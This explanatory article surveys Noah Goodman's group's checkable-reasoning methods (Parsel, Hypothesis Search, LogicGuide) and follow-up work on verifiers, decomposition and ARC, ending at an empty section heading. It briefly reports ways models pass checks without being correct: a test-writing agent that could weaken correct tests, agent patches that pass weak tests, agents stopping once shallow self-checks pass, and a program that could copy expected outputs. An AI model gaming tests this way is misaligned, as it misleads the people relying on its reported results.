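# Parsel, Hypothesis Search and LogicGuide: Noah Goodman's work on checkable reasoning with language models

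## The problem the three methods address and the procedure they share

Parsel, Hypothesis Search and LogicGuide are methods for making a language model state its reasoning in parts that a separate program can check. Researchers at Stanford University published them in 2022 and 2023, and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman co-authored all three papers. Parsel writes computer programs, Hypothesis Search infers a general rule from a few examples, and LogicGuide draws conclusions from assumptions given in ordinary English.

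A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The pick is partly random, so the same question can produce different answers, each of which is called a sample. The steps a model writes out before its final answer are called its chain of thought. Large models do better on mathematical word problems with a chain of thought than without one, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the steps are sound.

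### Two failures

Long programs are fragile because, as Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Parsel*, "each new token is a new chance to break the program." They were referring to an experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex. The experiment used artificial tasks built from 13 simple operations on a string of text, such as converting it to lowercase or removing every third character. A person who can program a few of these operations can chain any number of them, but the share of Codex's programs that worked fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each operation added. At that rate, five extra operations leave between one in 32 and one in 243 of the original successes. Current models write far longer programs than Codex could, but errors compound in the same way once programs are long enough for a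 model to start making mistakes.

True-or-false questions pose a different problem, because a model can answer them correctly through invalid reasoning. Suppose the assumptions are that every dog is a mammal and that Sam is a dog, and the question is whether Sam is a mammal. A model might write that Sam has fur, that furry things are mammals, and that the answer is therefore "true". The answer is right, but the assumptions don't mention fur. The LogicGuide paper, *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), describes models that read a problem correctly and then take invalid steps, or that give a final answer their own written steps do not support. Guessing scores 50% on such questions, so the number of right answers reveals little about the reasoning. This is harmful when researchers train a model on its own successful answers, as Zelikman's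 earlier method STaR does, because about half of the reasoning that is no better than guessing still ends in a correct answer, and the model learns from it.

Running a good test exposes a broken program. When bad reasoning leads to a right answer, however, a checker can find the mistake only by examining the steps.

### The shared procedure

A checker, here and throughout, is a program outside the language model that accepts or rejects a piece of the model's output. It may be a test suite, a set of examples or a logic system. All three methods use one, in this order:

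1. The model states an intermediate product. In Parsel this is an outline of functions, each with a description in words. In Hypothesis Search it is a hypothesis, meaning a proposed general rule that would explain the examples. In LogicGuide it is a formalization, a translation of the assumptions into a language that a logic system can process.
2. The model generates candidates from that product: several versions of each function, several programs for each rule, or the next deduction from the assumptions.
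3. The checker runs on the candidates.
4. The method keeps what passes.

Steps 2 and 3 rely on simple arithmetic. If each sample is independently right with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ samples is right with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. For $p = 5\%$ and $k = 64$, that is about 96%. In practice the probability is lower, because a model that misreads a problem once will often misread it again. Without a checker, nobody would know which of the 64 answers to keep. A checker can also pass a wrong answer, which is called a false positive, and how often this happens depends on what the checker tests.

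The intermediate product breaks the task into smaller pieces. An outline splits a program into parts that the model can solve and the checker can test separately, so one bad function no longer means discarding the whole program. A rule in words similarly separates finding the idea behind a puzzle from coding it.

LogicGuide departs from the list by combining generation and checking. Before the model writes a deduction, its logic system, a theorem-proving environment called Peano, works out which deductions are valid. The model can then write only one of these, so there are no invalid deductions to discard.

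| Method | What the model proposes | What the checker tests | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsel | An outline of functions in words, then several versions of each function in code | Whether a combination of versions gives the expected results on the tests | The program works on the inputs that the tests cover |
| Hypothesis Search | A rule in words, then Python programs that carry it out | Whether a program turns every example input into its example output | The program fits the given examples |
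| LogicGuide | Formal assumptions and a goal, then deductions | Whether each deduction follows from the assumptions and earlier deductions | The deductions follow from the assumptions as the model formalized them |

### Goodman and his co-authors

Goodman did not lead any of the three papers. Eric Zelikman, then Goodman's graduate student, is the first author of Parsel, which he wrote with Qian Huang, Gabriel Poesia, Goodman and Nick Haber. Ruocheng Wang and Zelikman share equal credit for *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), which they wrote with Poesia, Haber, Goodman and Yewen Pu of Autodesk Research. Poesia led LogicGuide, whose logic system comes from his earlier work with Goodman. Only Zelikman, Poesia and Goodman are named on all three papers.

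As of December 2026, Goodman is Professor of Psychology and of Computer Science at Stanford, according to the university's *Noah Goodman* page. eWeek's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* lists him and Zelikman among the five founders of the AI company humans&.

Goodman (2024) set out his view of reasoning in *Learning to Reason, Insights from Language Modeling*, a talk at MIT on October 1, 2024, that covers LogicGuide and several other projects from his group. He compared language models to the first airplanes. People who have only birds to study cannot easily tell the principles of flight from facts about feathers, and people who have only human minds to study face the same difficulty with intelligence. His interest in chain of thought starts from this comparison, and he asks why writing down steps that add no new information about the world should help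 a model or a person.

### Written steps as links between pieces of local knowledge

Goodman's answer is that experience comes in small neighborhoods. People see what is near them, and a document usually covers a few closely related things. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia article on France names Paris but typically leaves out the weather there, while the article on Paris describes it. A model that has rarely seen "France" next to that climate does better if it first writes down "Paris". In symbols, a model that has seldom met $A$ and $C$ together can still estimate one from the other through a linking variable $B$:

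$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

This holds when $B$ carries all of the influence that $A$ has on $C$.

To test the idea, the three researchers built small artificial worlds, which have the advantage that the true probabilities are known. Each was a Bayes net, a network of variables in which links show which variables directly influence which. A net had 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and the researchers drew a million snapshots from it as training text for a small language model. In the "local" condition, each snapshot showed only a cluster of neighboring variables. The researchers also picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not adjacent, and made sure that no snapshot contained both members of a pair. Then they asked the model to estimate one member from the other, either immediately or after generating values for other variables that the model itself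 selected.

Writing out other variables first gave clearly better estimates, but only after training on local snapshots. It made no substantial difference for a model whose snapshots showed nearly all the variables at once. It also did not correct the estimates of a model trained on clusters of variables with little influence on one another, because that model had learned no reliable links to chain together. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit does not come merely from writing more. When two variables had appeared together in local training, direct answers were already almost perfect. A model trained on complete snapshots, including the held-out pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well with direct answers as the locally trained model did with written steps.

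Prystawski and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple chain of variables, where only adjacent pairs appear together in training. The proof concerns an idealized learner that hedges its estimates towards a uniform guess. For a pair it has never seen together, its direct answer is the uniform guess. If it reasons through the intermediate variables instead, its answer gives some weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to the true probability and $1-\lambda$ to the uniform guess, so its error is $1-\lambda$ times that of the direct answer. The proof assumes nothing about the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and Goodman took this to mean that the effect is very general.

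Prystawski and colleagues give a persuasive account of why a chain of thought can help, but it supports the three methods only indirectly. Their artificial worlds contain no abstract concepts, and they say that their findings fit best where a model receives no worked examples of reasoning. Parsel, Hypothesis Search and LogicGuide mostly supply such examples.

Goodman also distinguished two purposes for the written steps. If they are meant to explain the model's reasoning to people, someone has to check that people can follow them and that they convey the reasoning faithfully. If they are internal computation, text that the model uses to improve its own answer, there is no particular reason why anyone should be able to read them. Goodman placed STaR in the second category and said that the group had not much minded if the steps drifted away from readable explanation. The three checkable methods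 also require some of the text to be in a form that a machine can run or test. That text may still be hard for a person to read, and it need not record how the model arrived at it.

### Search by an outside program and search inside the text

The chains of thought in the Bayes-net experiment wander. The model never detects a mistake or goes back to try something else, the way people do with hard problems. In Parsel and Hypothesis Search, the language model only writes proposals, and an ordinary program runs them, discards the failures and decides what to try next. The alternative is for the model to write out the whole search itself, including the dead ends, as one long text.

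Goodman's group suspected that language models seldom backtracked because people rarely publish their failed attempts (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Stream of Search (SoS)*). They studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a clean solution that reaches 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. A written-out search for the same puzzle goes through about thirty operations, moving between half-finished attempts, before it reaches 18 by another route. The group trained one small model from scratch on 500,000 clean solutions and another on 500,000 written-out searches, generated with 12 simple search strategies. Only about 57% of those searches reached the target.

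The model trained on the messy searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, compared with 25.73% for the model trained only on clean solutions. It still did slightly worse than the average of the search programs that produced its training data, though those programs had exact arithmetic and the model had to do its own. Further training that rewarded correct solutions added about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved roughly 36% of a set of training puzzles that the search programs had left unsolved, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the programs could solve.

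All of this concerns one game, and the method still needs an outside checker. The further training relied on a program that could tell whether a search had reached the target, so the check moved from when the model answers to when it is trained. Gandhi and colleagues expected outside search to remain more efficient on real tasks in the short run, but thought that search inside the text might do better later because a model can learn to improve it.

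Later models have moved a long way in that direction. By the time of the MIT talk, OpenAI had released o1, which Goodman said backtracks a lot. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined the written reasoning of more recent models and found that when models rechecked and corrected steps, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes training for this skill. The method raised average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks by 5.4 to 10.1 percentage points over a single pass, while generating at most 1.4 times as much text. Writing several full solutions and choosing among them took 4.47 to 8.27 times as much text as a single pass for comparable results.

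A model that checks its own work can repeat its mistake in the check, and some researchers still use a logic system to control the steps. In *LogicTrack* (2026), a model writes one step at a time, and a formal solver tests whether each step's conclusion follows before later steps can build on it. LogicGuide is the most similar of the three Stanford methods, but it prevents the model from writing an invalid deduction instead of checking the step afterward.

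## Parsel: splitting a program into functions and testing the combinations

Parsel is a small language for outlining programs, together with a synthesizer, software that turns an outline into working code. The language model first plans the solution in ordinary sentences, then turns the plan into an outline of functions, the self-contained pieces of code that make up a program. The model writes several versions of each function, usually in Python, and the synthesizer combines and tests them. A person can write the outline instead, in which case the model only writes the functions.

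### The outline

Each line of an outline is a description, a constraint or a reference. A description gives a function's name, its inputs and what it should do. A constraint is a test, written as an input and the output it should produce. A reference is just the name of a function described elsewhere in the outline, so several functions can share a helper and a function can call itself. Indentation shows which helpers belong to which function.

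Zelikman and colleagues give the example of connecting a group of cities at the lowest cost. Each road between two cities has a price, and so does an airport in each city. Any two cities with airports count as connected. The program should list the cities that get an airport. Shortened and reworded, the outline looks like this:

```
choose_airports(roads, airports): list the airports in the cheapest network
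[[0,3,3],[3,0,3],[3,3,0]], [10,10,10] -> []
    add_sky(roads, airports): add the sky as one more city
    cheapest_links(costs): find the cheapest links that join everything
    joined_to_sky(links): list cities linked to the sky; if only one, list none
```

The second line tests that the cheapest network has no airports when every road costs 3 and every airport costs 10. The full outline has three such tests for the top function and at least one for each helper. The solution treats the sky as an extra city, so building an airport becomes building a road to the sky. The task then becomes the textbook problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects the whole network. Codex did not seem able to solve the task from the top description alone.

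When the model writes the top function, its prompt lists only the helpers' names, inputs and descriptions, as if the helpers already existed. The synthesizer can therefore swap one version of a helper for another without changing anything else.

### The order of the search

The synthesizer starts with leaf functions, which use no other functions in the outline. If a leaf has tests, the synthesizer runs the model's versions of it until one passes, and keeps that version. It then moves up to the functions that use this leaf. With four functions and eight versions of each, this takes at most 32 trials.

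Parsel has to test some functions together. Functions that call each other cannot run separately, and a function without tests can only be checked through the functions that use it. Parsel represents both cases in a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function it depends on and an extra arrow from each untested function back to the functions that use it. The synthesizer then finds the strongly connected components, which are groups in which every function can be reached from every other by following the arrows. It searches each component jointly, trying combinations of function versions in random order until one passes all the tests in the group. A component with $n$ functions and $k$ versions of each has $k^n$ combinations, so one large component can make the search very slow.

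A model that splits up a problem by itself usually supplies no tests for the helper functions, so the whole outline forms a single component. In the experiments on competition problems, the synthesizer tried at most 100,000 combinations per outline and gave each one 0.04 seconds to run. If a search fails, Parsel can prompt the model for new versions of the helpers or for a finer split.

### What recombination gains

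Suppose that a program has four functions and that each version the model writes is right half the time, independently of the others. A whole program is then right with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$, and the probability that eight whole programs include a right one is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^8\approx 40\%$$

Eight versions of each function take about as much text as eight whole programs. The probability that every function has at least one right version is

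$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^8\right)^4\approx 98\%$$

The versions form $8^4 = 4{,}096$ combinations, of which 256 are right on average.

Zelikman and colleagues use a harder case, with six functions that are each right 10% of the time. Generating a million whole programs would give a 63% chance of success and would have taken 17.4 days with Codex. Generating ten versions of each function would take 18 seconds. This comparison overstates the advantage, because ten versions of each would succeed only about 8% of the time. Reaching 63% takes about 25 versions of each, or 150 short functions, which is still far less to generate than a million programs. But these versions can be combined in 244 million ways, and on average only one combination in a million is right. If every function has its own tests, 150 trials are enough to find the right versions. If only the finished program has tests,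 trying 100,000 random combinations would succeed at most about 10% of the time.

All of this assumes errors are independent. Suppose one description in ten is so unclear that the model implements it incorrectly every time. Then all four descriptions in the first example are usable only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time, and generating more versions of each function can't raise the success rate above that. A new outline may avoid the problem, so it is worth sampling several. Functions written separately can also be incompatible, for instance when one returns text and another takes a number.

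### Choosing a program with generated tests

For problems that come without tests, Parsel can use *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a Microsoft method that has a language model write tests as well as programs. Since some of these tests are wrong, a program does not have to pass all of them. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. For example, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, and a lone program that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT picks one of the first two. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of programs instead, which gives the tests more weight.

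CodeT works if wrong programs rarely agree with one another. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, it raised the success rate of the best Codex model from 47.0% to 65.8%. With a weaker Codex model, CodeT ranked a wrong group first on 53 problems even though the samples included a correct program. Chen and colleagues attributed most of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem. The same misunderstanding can produce wrong programs and wrong tests that confirm each other. On competition problems, where the generated tests were poor, the success rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.2%. Researchers still compare other methods with CodeT, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

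### The original experiments

The models in the Parsel experiments are long out of date, so the scores are now of historical interest. The main test used 1,000 competition-level problems from APPS, a collection of tasks from programming websites. Parsel solved 25.5% of them with Codex, using eight outlines per problem and 16 versions of each function, the equivalent of 128 programs per problem. The best earlier result was 14.5%, the share of problems for which at least one of 50 whole programs from Codex passed the tests. The larger number of programs may explain a good part of the difference. Codex's own success rate had risen from 6.3% with ten programs to 14.5% with 50, and it would have reached about 19% with 128 if it had kept gaining as much with every doubling.

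To test whether the outline mattered, Zelikman and colleagues also had Codex turn its plans directly into Python. This solved only 6% of a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 problems, a drop too large to be explained by the smaller sample. The direct programs also had a limit of 1,000 tokens, which probably made little difference, since Parsel's programs averaged 491. The experiment removed both the outline and the recombination, so it cannot separate their effects. It does suggest that the plan alone helped little, because Codex had done better with no plan.

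On HumanEval, GPT-4 with Parsel and generated tests solved 85.1% of the problems, compared with 67% for GPT-4 answering directly. GPT-4 with CodeT, the fairer comparison, solved 81.1% without any outlines. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating tests and choosing among several programs. The remaining four percentage points amount to six or seven problems.

One of the paper's authors also wrote outlines by hand for ten competition problems, and Parsel turned five of them into working programs. With outlines from the model, Parsel solved two. The sample is small, and the author was an expert on the method. The successful handwritten outlines also had tests for nearly every function, so the synthesizer could check the parts separately.

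Another experiment tested Parsel on writing plans for a robot in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The only automatic check was whether the simulator could execute a plan, and an executable plan was not always sensible. One of Parsel's plans for washing teeth included plugging in the sink and pouring toothpaste into the toothbrush. Twenty people also ranked plans for accuracy, and they preferred Parsel's to those of an earlier method in 69% of comparisons.

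Parsel also depended on a capable model. CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, solved none of 25 randomly chosen APPS problems in the same set-up.

### A wrong program that passes every test

The airport program passes all its tests but is still wrong. The counterexample below is an independent calculation, not from the Parsel paper.

For example, a road between two cities might cost 5, and their airports 3 and 4. The program adds the sky as a third city, and each airport links its city to the sky. Joining all three takes two links, so the program picks the cheapest two and builds both airports for 7, although the road alone would connect the cities for 5.

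The mistake is in the outline, which forces the network to include the sky even when no airports are needed. An exception removes the airport if there is only one, but with two cities the program still goes wrong whenever the road costs more than either airport alone but less than both together. None of the three tests for the top function covers such a case. Every helper does what its description asks, so sampling more versions of the helpers would not fix the program. A correct outline would also find the cheapest network that uses only roads and compare the two totals.

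Searching through many combinations increases the chance that a wrong program will pass weak tests. Suppose every candidate is wrong but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 0.8% for eight whole programs and 98% for 4,096 independent candidates. Combinations that share functions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a larger search still needs stricter tests.

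Wrong programs also pass the tests that people write for real software. In SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, an AI agent writes a patch that must pass the project's own tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original ones. To create the stronger tests, they had a language model write tests for lines of code that the original tests neglected, then write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and finally add tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, the original tests used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they failed when the password was a number.

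Researchers can estimate how much a test suite misses by planting small faults in correct programs and counting how many the tests detect. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark whose tests and reference solutions they had audited. The complete test suite caught 82.6% of the planted faults, and the hidden tests used for grading caught 74.8%. Some of the planted changes may be harmless, but even audited tests evidently miss some faults.

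Parsel treats its tests as fixed, but in the newer *TDD-Agent* (2026), a language model writes tests first and then the program, and it can revise either one after a failure. If the tests pass, the model is prompted to consider adding harder ones. Being able to revise tests lets the model correct a wrong one, but also lets it weaken a correct one to make its program pass. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that the program is correct, unless someone else controls some of the tests.

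### Decomposition with newer models

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026), Parsel's most direct successor, trains models to write outlines and functions. It found that without this training, models do worse when they split a problem. Given the same number of tokens, Llama 3.1 8B solved 26.6% of a set of competition problems with whole programs, but only 14.5% with outlines and recombined functions. One possible reason is that models have seen fewer programs written this way. Only 65% of the solutions in a large training set contained functions.

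Decugis and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. They first trained one copy of the model to write outlines, then another to write the functions. After training, the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did better than models trained to write whole programs, but only with a large budget. The table shows the share of 279 problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems.

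| Tokens per problem | Best whole-program method | DecompRL |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 19% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 39% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 41% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 46% | 48% |

DecompRL can use more total compute than another method that generates the same number of tokens, because it runs up to 4,096 combinations per outline. In one measurement, producing 512 candidates took about 4,000 tokens instead of 198,000, but total time fell only from 14,000 to 11,900 seconds because most of it went into running the programs. During training, the model also drifted towards outlines with fewer functions. An outline with a single function is an ordinary program, so recombination gains nothing. Decugis and colleagues recommend DecompRL for finding solutions to hard problems, which other models can then learn from, but say that ordinary training is more efficient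 when a model is already strong.

Stronger models have also made splitting unnecessary for many problems of this kind. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), the open models Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b solved 87% and 89% of 1,055 LiveCodeBench tasks directly, writing an average of about 23,000 and 11,000 tokens of reasoning. These tasks differ from those in the table, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large.

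Other results are mixed. In *Lang-PINN* (2025), generating physics software in parts more than doubled the success rate on six equations. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) cites several benchmarks on which prompts asking for modular code did better than other planning prompts, including with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But the review *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which modular code did not consistently improve results.

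The best evidence on current models comes from much larger tasks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a main agent that could hand parts of the job to others. It used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model. The agents had to build whole programs, and hidden tests scored the results. The study tested splitting the work but not Parsel's recombination, because the agents did not write several versions of each part and search through the combinations.

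On randomly chosen tasks, splitting the work raised the share of hidden tests passed by about one to five percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. In runs of many hours on three hard tasks, splitting finished clearly ahead at equal cost on one task and behind on another, and its lead on the third was too small to be reliable.

Much of the benefit of splitting up hard tasks seems to come from extra checking. Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. When it rebuilt a database tool, for example, its tests never connected to a database. The tasks included a working copy of the program to be rebuilt, so the researchers told the agent to try every part of that copy first and to compare its work against it before finishing. This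 instruction raised the single agent's average score on 15 hard tasks by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Splitting the work raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping. The instruction didn't improve its score, and splitting the work added only 2.8 points.

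## Hypothesis Search: guessing a rule in words and testing it as code

A Parsel task comes with a description of what the program should do. In Hypothesis Search, the model has only examples of inputs and outputs and has to infer the rule that connects them. Wang and colleagues tested the method mainly on ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a few training examples, which are pairs of input and output grids that all follow the same rule. The solver has to apply that rule to a new test grid.

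### From example grids to a tested program

Here is a small puzzle with two training examples. The digits stand for colors, and 0 is the black background.

```
Input    Output        Input    Output
3 3 8    0 0 5         5 5 2    0 0 0
3 7 0    0 7 3         1 0 0    0 0 1
5 0 0    8 3 3         0 0 0    2 5 5
```

The rule is to rotate the grid by 180 degrees, which takes one instruction in Python. Other puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and rules that are harder to spot. In one, two 4-by-4 patterns lie above and below a yellow line, and the output is green wherever exactly one of the patterns has a colored cell. Wang and colleagues put both puzzles in the prompt, with the rules written out, to show GPT-4 what a good hypothesis looks like. The method then has six steps:

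1. GPT-4 writes 64 hypotheses. Each describes the input grid, the size of the output grid and the transformation.
2. GPT-4 sorts the 64 rules into eight groups and merges each group into one rule. In another version of the method, a person reads all 64 and picks a correct one, if there is any.
3. GPT-4 writes eight Python programs for each remaining rule.
4. The checker runs the programs on the training examples and accepts one that reproduces every output grid exactly.
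5. If no program passes, GPT-4 revises them, using the error message or the first example that a program got wrong. It gets up to three rounds of repair.
6. The accepted program produces the answer for the test grid. If no program has passed, the one that fits the most examples is used instead.

Because of the last step, the method gives an answer even when every program has failed the check. Anyone who needs reliable answers should treat those cases separately.

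### Why a few guesses can be enough

The method grew out of Bayesian models of how people learn, a field in which Goodman has worked since at least 2008. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a huge set of possible rules and gives each rule $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, which expresses how plausible it is before any examples. After seeing the examples $D$, the learner reweighs the rules by how well they explain them:

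$$P(h\mid D)\propto P(D\mid h)\,P(h)$$

For an exact rule, $P(D\mid h)$ is 1 if the rule reproduces every example and 0 if it does not. To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, the learner lets the surviving rules vote in proportion to their probabilities:

$$P(y\mid x,D)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h\mid D)$$

People can't go through every possible rule, and they don't seem to try. Wang and colleagues cite a 2014 paper in which Edward Vul, Goodman and two others say that people probably get by with just a few hypotheses. Wang's team also cites research suggesting that people use general ideas to guide their search for specific ones. Hypothesis Search similarly uses a sentence describing the rule to guide the search for a program.

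Wang and colleagues compare their method to importance sampling, a standard way of estimating a sum like the one above from a small number of samples. It draws rules from some convenient distribution $q$ and corrects for that choice by giving each rule a weight:

$$w_i=\frac{P(D\mid h_i)\,P(h_i)}{q(h_i)}$$

Here $q$ is the language model, which is given the examples and so proposes promising rules far more often than blind guessing would. The comparison is loose, because the method never computes the weights and just accepts a program that passes. Wang and colleagues say the comparison holds only if false positives are rare. In that case nearly all passing programs give the same, correct answer on the test grid, so their weights hardly matter. If false positives are common, the prior matters, because the examples alone can't separate a natural rule from a contrived one that fits equally well.

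### What the rules in words added

The main experiment used 100 tasks drawn at random from ARC's 400 public training tasks. The human-written rules came from an earlier collection of people's descriptions of the puzzles.

| Method | Solved before repairs | Solved after up to three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predict the output grid directly | 17% | – |
| State a rule in words and apply it without code | 19% | – |
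| Write 64 programs without stating a rule | 23% | – |
| Write programs from eight summarized rules | 24% | 30% |
| Write programs from a rule that a person picked out of 64 | 26% | 33% |
| Write programs from a rule that a person wrote | 38% | 45% |

Most of the gain from 23% to 30% may come from repairs, which Wang and colleagues describe only for the versions with rules. Before repairs, programs written from the summarized rules solved just one more task than programs written without a rule. Good rules clearly did help. With a human-written rule, GPT-4 solved 38 tasks using eight programs per task, compared with 23 using 64 programs per task without a rule. An older program that searches through combinations of hand-designed grid operations, with no language model, solved 43.

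The benefit of stating a rule is easier to see on two simpler collections, where the versions with and without rules generated a similar number of programs. On 108 tasks from 1D-ARC, whose grids have only one row, GPT-4 solved 39.6% directly, 61.1% with programs alone and 73.1% with rules and programs. On 100 tasks from List Functions, which require turning one list of numbers into another, the scores were 31%, 59% and 69%.

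Stating a rule did not improve GPT-4's score on SyGuS, a set of 89 text-editing tasks similar to those that Excel can complete from examples. GPT-4 solved 94.3% of the tasks with or without a stated rule, and three of the five it missed contained mistakes in their examples. The score measures only whether a program fits the given examples, not whether it would work on new ones.

Writing a rule as code helped even when the rule was right. GPT-4 solved 45% of ARC tasks when it turned human-written rules into programs, but 19% when it applied a rule itself, whether the model or a person had written it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also found that GPT-4 was poor at applying rules. They had it propose rules for MiniSCAN, in which the solver translates made-up commands into sequences of symbols. A conventional program applying those rules got more than 80% of the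 tasks entirely right, while GPT-4 got almost none entirely right when it applied them itself.

### Where the method lost tasks, and what it cost

GPT-4 proposed 64 rules per task, but they included a correct one for only 49 of the 100 tasks. It turned the correct rule into a working program for 33 of those. GPT-4 received the grids as text and had trouble with complex shapes and with relations such as one shape containing another. Sampling more rules helped, with diminishing returns. The older GPT-3.5 mostly wrote meaningless rules for ARC, but it solved 27% of the tasks when given human-written rules.

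A rule that is clear to a person can also be too vague for a model. One human-written rule mentioned a "color pattern on the left side" of the grid, which GPT-4 took to mean the first three columns. GPT-4's own version called it a "3x3 colored square", which led to a correct program. Merging rules tended to make them vaguer and sometimes dropped the correct one.

Testing all 64 rules would have avoided the summary, but it was too expensive in 2023. Testing one rule could cost up to \$1.50 for eight programs and two rounds of repair, so 64 rules could cost \$96 per task, or \$9,600 for the experiment. Eight rules cost at most \$12 per task. Wang and colleagues also tried having GPT-3 rank the rules by how probable they made the examples, but the ranking put a correct rule in the top 16 on only 10 of 21 tasks, so it would have discarded too many correct rules.

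Hypothesis Search treats the 33% for human-selected rules as a rough lower bound on what testing all 64 would achieve. It also calls this result "on par" with human-written rules, although its table gives 45% for those. The phrase is probably left over from an earlier run on 40 tasks with an older version of GPT-4, in which both scored 37.5% and the summarized rules scored 27.5%. People still widely quote the earlier figures, but the run on 100 tasks is better evidence.

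Wang and colleagues also used Parsel for the coding step. On 40 tasks with human-written rules, it raised the number solved from 15 to 19 (37.5% to 47.5%). But on 13 tasks for which GPT-4 had found a correct rule itself, Parsel lowered the number solved from 12 to nine (92% to 69%), even though it sampled four outlines with eight programs each, compared with eight programs in total without Parsel. Wang and colleagues suspect that the outline adds another translation step where errors can occur. Both results are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

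### Programs that fit the examples and are still wrong

Wang and colleagues report that, with one exception, programs that fit all the training examples also gave the right answer on the test grid. This is plausible for ARC because the program has to reproduce entire grids. A 10-by-10 grid with ten possible colors can be filled in $10^{100}$ ways, so a program unrelated to the rule has practically no chance of matching several grids by luck.

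A program can pass the training examples and still be wrong. In the rotation puzzle, a program that always produces a 3-by-3 grid could pass both examples and then fail on a 4-by-4 test grid. GPT-4 is also given the training outputs when it writes a program, so it could in principle copy them into the code, and the program would pass the check without containing any rule.

The method also solved only a few dozen ARC tasks, so the true share of false positives could be as high as about 10%, even though only one was found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of task may need more protection against false positives.

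Qiu and colleagues found that proposing more rules per round lowered accuracy on MiniSCAN. GPT-4 proposed rules in up to three rounds, and the method kept the rule from each round that fit the most examples. It solved 95% of the tasks with one rule per round, but only 85% with five. They suggest that choosing among more rules by their fit to the given examples favored rules that worked only on those examples. Parsel has the same problem when it searches many combinations with weak tests.

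Models that predict outputs directly can be right without finding the rule. Qiu and colleagues measured this by counting both the test items a method got right and the tasks on which it got every item right.

| Method | List Functions: items | List Functions: whole tasks | MiniARC: items | MiniARC: whole tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct prediction | 65.1% | 39.6% | 33.1% | 13.8% |
| Stated rules, run as code | 71.2% | 61.2% | 18.7% | 14.6% |

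On MiniARC, a version of ARC with 5-by-5 grids, direct prediction got far more items right but solved no more tasks completely. Some of its correct answers probably came from pattern matching. A program is more consistent because it applies the same rule to every item, but a wrong program can fail on all of them.

Researchers now call the two approaches induction, which constructs a rule, and transduction, which predicts the output directly. Transduction has become much stronger on ARC. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) treated the puzzles as pictures and trained a neural network to turn each input image directly into an output image, without producing a rule that a person could read or a checker could run. With additional training on each new puzzle, the network reached 60.4% on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1.

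The two approaches can also complement each other. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe a program search that uses no neural network and looks for the programs that compress the examples best. This favors simple rules over contrived ones, as a Bayesian prior can. The search also keeps a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities. It scored 13.33% on its own on the public tasks of the harder ARC-AGI-2, and 31.53% on the 2025 contest leaderboard when combined with the neural system that won the contest. Case and Danger conclude that the combination does better than either part.

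### Rules and programs on ARC since 2023

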